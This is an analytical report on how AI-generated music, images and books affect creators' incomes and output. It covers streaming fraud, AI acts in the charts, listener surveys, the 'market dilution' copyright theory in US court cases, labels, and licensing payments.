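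The effect on listeners depends on how much of a genre's new music is AI-generated. An extra pop song changes little if AI tracks make up 40% of new pop releases. But in a genre with only a few hundred new recordings a year, a single bulk producer could release more than all the musicians combined, and a person searching for the genre would mostly find imitations that don't sound like it. Nobody seems to have measured whether this has happened, or how varied the AI music on streaming services is. Pop melodies were becoming simpler long before AI, so comparing songs from before and after 2024 wouldn't be enough to show AI's effect on variety.

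### Fraud and the royalty pool

Deezer says that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that bots played the songs to collect royalties. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay royalties from a shared pool. An artist with 1% of all streams gets 1% of the money, so each fake stream slightly reduces what everyone else is paid.

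In one well-known case, Michael Smith of North Carolina pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud after using AI songs and bots to collect more than $8 million in royalties, according to *AI Music Hit 44% of All Uploads. Now What?* (giacomo.mov). AI songs probably make this kind of fraud easier to hide, because ten million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but a thousand plays each of ten thousand songs might not.

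How much royalty money AI tracks take from musicians depends mostly on whether the service catches fake streams. Suppose AI tracks get 2 of every 100 streams and 85% of those are fraudulent. A service that detects the fraud removes 1.7 streams, leaving AI tracks with 0.3 of the remaining 98.3, or about 0.3% of the royalty pool. A musician who would otherwise have earned $10,000 loses about $31. If the service catches nothing, AI tracks collect 2% of the pool and the musician loses $200.

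If AI tracks account for 1% or 3% of streams, and 85% of those streams are detected as fraudulent and excluded, AI tracks get about 0.15% or 0.46% of the royalty pool. But 85% is Deezer's upper figure. If only half of the AI streams were fraudulent, AI tracks would get about 1% of the pool.

Wu and colleagues also estimated from play counts that AI music earned about 0.3% of Spotify's royalties. The match is partly luck, because their estimate includes any fake plays that Spotify failed to remove and leaves out AI songs that Deezer's detector missed. Apple's figure of less than 0.5% of listening is similar, though, so it seems safe to say that AI music earned well under 1% of royalties on the large services in early 2026.

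Fraud detection protects musicians' royalties only from streams generated by bots. If AI songs attracted 20% of real listening, the share of sales that AI books reached in self-published genre fiction, they would receive about 20% of the royalty pool.

### AI acts in the charts

A few AI acts have attracted real audiences. The German broadcaster DW reports that the Velvet Sundown, a band that turned out to be AI, reached a million monthly listeners on Spotify in the summer of 2025. In November, "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads. Xania Monet, whose songs reached the gospel and R&B charts, signed a record deal worth $3 million.

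Monet is an invented singer, but her lyrics are poems by Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet who uses Suno to turn them into songs, so the music is AI-assisted in that sense. It could also be an example of what cheap production should make possible, since someone who can write lyrics but can't sing or pay for a studio has found an audience.

A number one on a download chart means much less than it used to, because most people now stream. AI Musicpreneur quotes Michael Nash, an executive at Universal Music, as saying that 2,500 downloads at $0.99 can be enough to reach number one, so an act's makers could get there by spending about $2,500 on their own song. Nash's company competes with AI acts, but the arithmetic is easy to check and his point seems fair.

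AI acts also have trouble keeping an audience. After a human musician's first big hit, the typical later track gets 16 times as many plays a day as the earlier ones did, compared with five times as many for AI musicians. Wu and colleagues think this is because listeners are less inclined to follow an AI act, which fits Adler's idea that people want stars they can talk about. But they defined a big hit as one in the top 1% of its own group, and the top 1% of AI songs are much less popular than the top 1% of human ones, so they would be expected to give later songs a smaller boost.

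Australia's official charts have excluded wholly AI-generated tracks since 31 August 2026. The charts rely on musicians to declare these tracks, according to Interspace Music, a music trade blog. This is a weak test, because nearly a third of the artists SubmitHub flagged denied using AI.

### What listeners can tell, and what they want

In November 2025 Deezer and the polling company Ipsos played two AI songs and one real one to 9,000 people in eight countries. Only 3% identified all three correctly, which is the source of the widely quoted result that 97% couldn't tell which were which. That is far worse than guessing. Someone who guessed at random for each song would get all three right one time in eight, or one time in three if they knew that exactly one was real. Unless many people declined to answer, most people must have made the same mistake, perhaps because the real song sounded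 artificial. The test shows that some AI songs pass as human, but three songs are too few to show how often.

In the same survey a year later, which Deezer (2026) published in November, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer compared this with the libraries of more than 53,000 people who had joined from other services in October, and 57% of those had at least one AI track. The two groups are different people, and a single track was enough to count. If one saved song in a thousand were AI-generated, 57% of people with about 840 saved songs would have at least one. So the figure suggests that AI music has reached most listeners, but it doesn't mean they play much of it.

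Respondents were mostly wary of AI music, and 67% thought AI could reduce creativity in music, up three points in a year. Fully AI tracks should be kept out of the main charts, according to 60%. Opinion changed most in the United States, where the share who saw AI as a valuable tool for musicians fell 17 points to 37%, compared with 61% in Brazil. Deezer sells its detector to other companies, so it gains from demand for labels on AI music, but Luminate also found that American listeners became more uncomfortable with AI music during 2025.

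What people say in surveys may differ from what they do. Curators on SubmitHub approved 16% of songs that were probably AI, compared with 31% of other songs. That gap reflects both the quality of the songs and dislike of AI, because curators could check for AI before they decided. In the 2026 survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. Deezer plans to introduce a switch for this before the end of 2026, and the number of people who turn it on will be better evidence than survey answers.

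## Will people keep making new work if AI takes part of the market?

AI music earns so little on streaming services that it is unlikely to have driven many musicians to give up. But AI's share of the market for images and books has grown quickly, and some artists fear a slow decline in new work. The argument is that AI works take sales from human ones, so some people create less or stop. Later models, which are trained largely on human work, would then have less new material to learn from.

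There is more evidence that AI takes sales from human creators than that they respond by making less work. On the stock-image platform, sales of non-AI images fell by about 30%, and artists who didn't use AI left or uploaded less. In self-published genre fiction, AI books have taken a growing share of sales and revenue per book has fallen in most genres, but established authors don't seem to have cut back. In music, AI has barely begun to take part of the market.

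The last two steps are mostly projections. Fewer human works wouldn't necessarily mean fewer original works, since many AI images on the stock platform looked unlike anything already there. Developers can also keep their old training data, so their models needn't get worse at what they do now. But the models would lack any new styles that artists would otherwise have invented. A model trained only on records from before 1970, for example, would have no hip-hop to imitate.

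How many people stop making new work depends on how much money and effort it takes as well as how much it earns. Suppose readers spend $1 million a year on a genre, and 1,000 novels earn $1,000 each, just enough to keep their authors writing. If AI novels take 20% of the spending, human novels earn $800 each, and authors quit until the remaining 800 earn $1,000 again. But if AI tools also cut the work of writing a novel by a fifth, $800 might be enough and nobody would quit. Something like this happened after Napster, when record sales collapsed but releases tripled because recording had become much cheaper.

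Readers' loss also depends on which 200 novels disappear. If they are the ones that would have sold least, hardly anyone will notice. If nobody can tell in advance which novels will succeed, the 200 are closer to a random fifth, and about a fifth of human-written bestsellers disappear with them, which is the random long tail in reverse. On the Japanese art site Pixiv, illustrators who sold their work cut their posting by more than average after an image generator arrived, while the less prolific half posted slightly more. The first to leave may therefore be people who need the income, and they aren't necessarily the least talented.

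### Commissions and incomes

Freelancers are more exposed than novelists because a client can switch to a chatbot between one job and the next. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou used difference-in-differences on data from Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers. After ChatGPT came out, freelancers in exposed occupations such as copywriting saw their contracts fall by about 2% and their earnings by about 5%, relative to freelancers in less exposed occupations. Good past ratings didn't reduce these losses.

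Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu counted job posts on another large freelancing site. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work had fallen by about 21% compared with posts for jobs that depend on manual skills. Posts for image work fell by about 17% after image generators came out.

These studies are well designed, but they cover only the first months, when the tools were much weaker than they are now. They also measure commissioned work, much of it marketing copy and logos, so they don't show that anyone wrote fewer novels. Losing commissions can still affect fiction indirectly, because a novelist who pays the rent by writing brochures has less time for fiction if she has to take a full-time job instead.

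Evidence on artists' total incomes is much weaker. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (Bhargava, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a student paper from Duke University, cites the first UK Musicians' Census, from 2023, which found that musicians earned an average of £20,700 a year from music and that 43% earned less than £14,000. Those who relied only on music averaged about £30,000, below the national median of about £33,000.

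The census covers one year, before AI songs arrived in large numbers, so it is only a baseline for measuring a loss. Later surveys would also have to separate the effects of AI from those of other changes, such as Brexit. Among British musicians whose incomes Brexit had affected, 87% said they earned less in 2023.

### The forecast of a 24% loss

The most widely quoted figure comes from a 2024 forecast by CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other authors, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. According to Bhargava and colleagues, it puts 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, which would be a loss of €4 billion in that year and €10 billion in total.

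CISAC and PMP Strategy based their forecast on estimates that AI music will take 20% of streaming revenue by 2028 and make up 60% of the content of music libraries, which supply ready-made tracks for films and advertisements. CISAC has an interest in a high figure because its members would collect many of the licence fees it wants AI companies to pay.

If losses grow steadily to €4 billion in 2028 and total €10 billion over five years, the forecast implies that creators would lose about €1.5 billion to €2 billion in 2026. That is roughly a tenth of their revenue, which is about €17 billion if €4 billion is 24% of it. A loss that large is hard to reconcile with AI music's share of streaming royalties, which was well under 1% in early 2026. Library music may have lost a larger share of its revenue, but it is a small part of the business.

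To reach 20% of streaming revenue by 2028, AI music would need to increase its share at least fortyfold in about two years. That isn't impossible, since Krass reports in *AI-Assisted Writing* that books with substantial AI text, which hardly existed before 2023, made up about 12% of sales in a sample of self-published genre fiction released since then. But Deezer and Spotify have restricted recommendations of AI music, and Amazon has not done the same with AI books. The 20% forecast looks more like a bad case than the most likely one.

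### Less time on each picture

AI may also change how much effort people put into the work they do make. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, asked 219 professional and student artists to illustrate two passages from well-known novels in up to 150 minutes each. For the second picture, 168 randomly chosen artists could use Tiamat, an image generator similar to Midjourney, and about 79% of them did. The other 51 worked without AI both times. Prizes of up to 10,000 yuan for the best pictures gave the artists a reason to try hard.

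The researchers recorded the artists at work and took a snapshot of each picture every 15 minutes. At least five experts scored each image out of 100 without knowing who had used AI. With AI, artists averaged 53 points after 15 minutes, a score that took them an hour without it. But their pictures stopped improving measurably after about an hour, while pictures made without AI kept improving for two hours. Among artists who worked for the full 150 minutes, AI made no clear difference to quality.

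Access to AI cut the average working time by 24 minutes. Of the artists who used it, 77% spent less time than on their first picture, and many stopped after about an hour. About 36% scored lower than they had without AI, and most of these had also spent less time. Chen and colleagues call this a "mediocrity trap" and conclude that artists sacrificed quality to save time.

That conclusion is too strong. Average quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations with access to AI, though the increase could be due to chance. There were fewer poor pictures and more excellent ones. The 36% figure also needs a comparison. Any artist's two pictures will differ in quality, so even without AI about half of artists should do worse the second time, unless practice helps.

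The artists seem to have followed the same sensible rule with and without AI, stopping when more work no longer improved the picture much. An artist who normally takes 140 minutes and saves 24 could use the time to make about 20% more pictures. Whether the best of these would be better than the best made without AI depends on how many tries the artist makes, and the experiment allowed only one with AI.

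A more worrying result for the long run is that artists' performance on the first and second pictures was less correlated among AI users (0.13) than in the control group (0.43). If drawing skill matters less to the finished picture, fewer people may spend years learning it, and some of those years may be when artists develop a style of their own. The experiment covered only two pictures, so it can't test this.

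Chen and colleagues add that variety held up, but their evidence is that the similarity between pictures didn't decline, which would also be true if the pictures had become more alike.

### Market dilution as a legal argument

Lawyers in American copyright cases now argue about the early steps of the same chain. Developers usually copied the books they trained on without permission, and they defend this as fair use. A judge deciding whether a use is fair weighs its purpose, the kind of work copied, how much of it was copied and the effect on the market for the original. A use that serves a new purpose, called "transformative", counts in the copier's favour.

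Market dilution is harm to authors' sales from works that don't copy anyone's text. For example, a model trained on romance novels might produce so many new ones that each human author sells less. A pirated novel, by contrast, reduces sales because people read it instead of buying the original.

The theory comes from *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors sued over the use of their books to train Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria repeatedly asked at the hearing whether AI works could flood the market, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). In his June 2025 ruling, as Chakrabarty and colleagues quote it, he wrote that "indirect substitution is still substitution". If a reader buys an AI romance instead of a human one, the AI book has replaced the human one, even if it copies none of its sentences.

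Chhabria still ruled for Meta because the authors hadn't supported this argument with evidence. He called his decision "limited". Law firm Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) notes that, under his reasoning, dilution could defeat fair use even when training is highly transformative.

Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup had taken a different view in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote his argument that someone who memorised the modern classics and then imitated a blend of their best writing would not break the law. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), Chhabria rejected the comparison with human writers because a student writer produces a few competing books in a lifetime, while one person with a model can produce hundreds in a year. The US Copyright Office partly agreed with Chhabria. It called dilution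 "uncharted territory" but thought the law's wording and purpose justified considering it.

Many copyright scholars and advocates think dilution is simply competition. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points to a case from 2000 about software that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. The court accepted the software as a legitimate rival to Sony's console, although Sony lost some sales. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly argues that Julia Quinn, who wrote *Bridgerton*, has no right to keep non-infringing AI-assisted romances off the market if readers choose them over her books.

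This is a serious objection, because copyright has never protected authors from rivals who write in the same genre. Chhabria's side can reply that those rivals didn't have to copy the author's books to compete. The two sides then disagree about whether the harm has to come from the author's own words reaching readers, or whether it is enough that copying those words made the competing product possible.

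No appeals court has answered that question. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on summaries written by Thomson Reuters. This was the first US appeals court decision on AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). But Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters by using its summaries for much the same purpose. Ross's system also didn't generate text.

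The biggest test is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling about a dozen combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide on fair use without a trial, and he has not yet ruled. Of the 56 briefs filed by outside groups, Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the companies and 8 for neither, with at least 44 discussing dilution. Kang works for Authors Alliance, which filed a brief against the dilution theory. The US government also supports fair use, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

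In another case, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that on 21 October the judge seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery", so the hearings don't clearly favor either side.

Plaintiffs now have more evidence than those in *Kadrey* did. A brief from entertainment unions quotes an early OpenAI employee who predicted that, as the models improved, genre novelists would worry more about AI replacing them on Amazon. Chakrabarty and colleagues also connect their study of self-published fiction to the court cases. But the study's headline growth figures would be easy to attack, because its sample contains almost nothing from early 2023. Plaintiffs would also have to show that copying their books made a difference, because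 a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright text could probably write romances too.

### Would people create anyway?

Many people would make art for little or no money, and the musicians' census suggests that many already do. More than half of the respondents needed other jobs to keep their music careers going. But the census leaves out people who had already given up, so it can't measure how many musicians quit because of low pay.

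The history is mixed. Musicians released more songs after Napster even though they earned less from them, but Italian composers wrote more operas once copyright let them charge for each performance. Much of the difference is probably that recording had become much cheaper, while writing an opera took as much work as ever.

Motives other than pay are therefore likely to sustain some art forms better than others. Someone with a day job can write poems or songs in the evening, but few people can make a feature film or research a long biography that way. People working only for pleasure may also make different things. Rossini's complaint about the theatres in Naples suggests that even a great composer works less hard when the fee is low.

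### Do audiences care who made it?

If people value human work more once they know who made it, human artists could charge more or keep a loyal public. Researchers have tested whether people do by telling them, sometimes falsely, that a machine made a piece of music. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) reviews these experiments and finds mixed results. Three studies found no consistent bias against AI music. In others, people felt less awe, or lowered their ratings after learning that AI had made the music. In one experiment, listeners rated identical piano performances more highly if they believed that a person was playing.

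Bias against AI music seems to depend on genre. In one set of studies, people liked classical music less when told that AI had composed it, but being told this made no difference for electronic music. Irish folk musicians also showed signs of bias. People may care more about who made the music when they see it as a tradition or a display of skill.

Stammer and colleagues had 178 people each rate 18 AI-generated clips in styles from trance to bossa nova. They told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. A third group had to guess whether each clip was by AI or a person. People's general attitude to AI best predicted how much they liked the clips. The public is wary of AI music now, but that could change as people get used to it.

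A label might therefore help human artists with some audiences, but the experiments are weak evidence about sales. Participants rate short clips, and someone who rates a song slightly lower may still leave it playing in the background. Concerts, signed books and commissions are more promising for artists, because people pay partly for contact with the artist.

### Labels

People who prefer human work can choose it only if they know which work is human. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, offers a "Human Authored" mark for books. The music shop Bandcamp banned AI music in January 2026 (Woodbridge and O'Hare, *Dream Machine*, 2026). A ban is simpler for buyers than a label, but both depend on honest declarations or accurate detectors.

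Neither artists' own statements nor AI detectors are reliable, because some artists deny using AI and a fine-tuned model's prose can usually get past a detector. If a "human" label raises sales, it also gives people a reason to lie. Labels on human work will probably be most trustworthy when artists can show evidence of their process, such as drafts or recordings. Providing this evidence is more work for small creators than for large companies.

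### Paying for training

Licences could return some of the lost income to artists. About 10,000 people and organisations used an online form to respond to the UK government's consultation on AI and copyright. According to Woodbridge and O'Hare, 88% of them wanted to require AI companies to get a licence in every case, and 3% preferred the government's plan to let companies use works unless the owners opted out. Respondents chose to take part, so the results reflect the views of motivated rights holders rather than the public.

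The Copyright Alliance (2026), a group of rights holders, argues in its brief in the OpenAI case that strong licensing markets for AI training already exist. Some deals exist, but the known payments to individual authors are small. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book for a three-year licence. If a book earns its author $5,000 a year and loses 20% of its sales to AI books, the author would lose $3,000 over three years, and the fee would nearly cover that loss. It would cover much less of the same percentage loss on a successful book, and most authors have had no offer.

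The largest payment so far is a legal settlement, not a licence fee. Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the deal won final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers nearly half a million books, at about $3,000 each before lawyers' fees. It compensates authors for past copying but doesn't pay them for new books.

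A lasting market for licences would do more to encourage new work. If human art became scarce and developers needed it to train models, they would have a reason to pay for it, which would weaken the last step of the argument. But if training is fair use, a developer can buy one copy of a new novel for $15 and train on it without a licence. Developers would then all benefit from a steady supply of new books without having to pay authors to write them.
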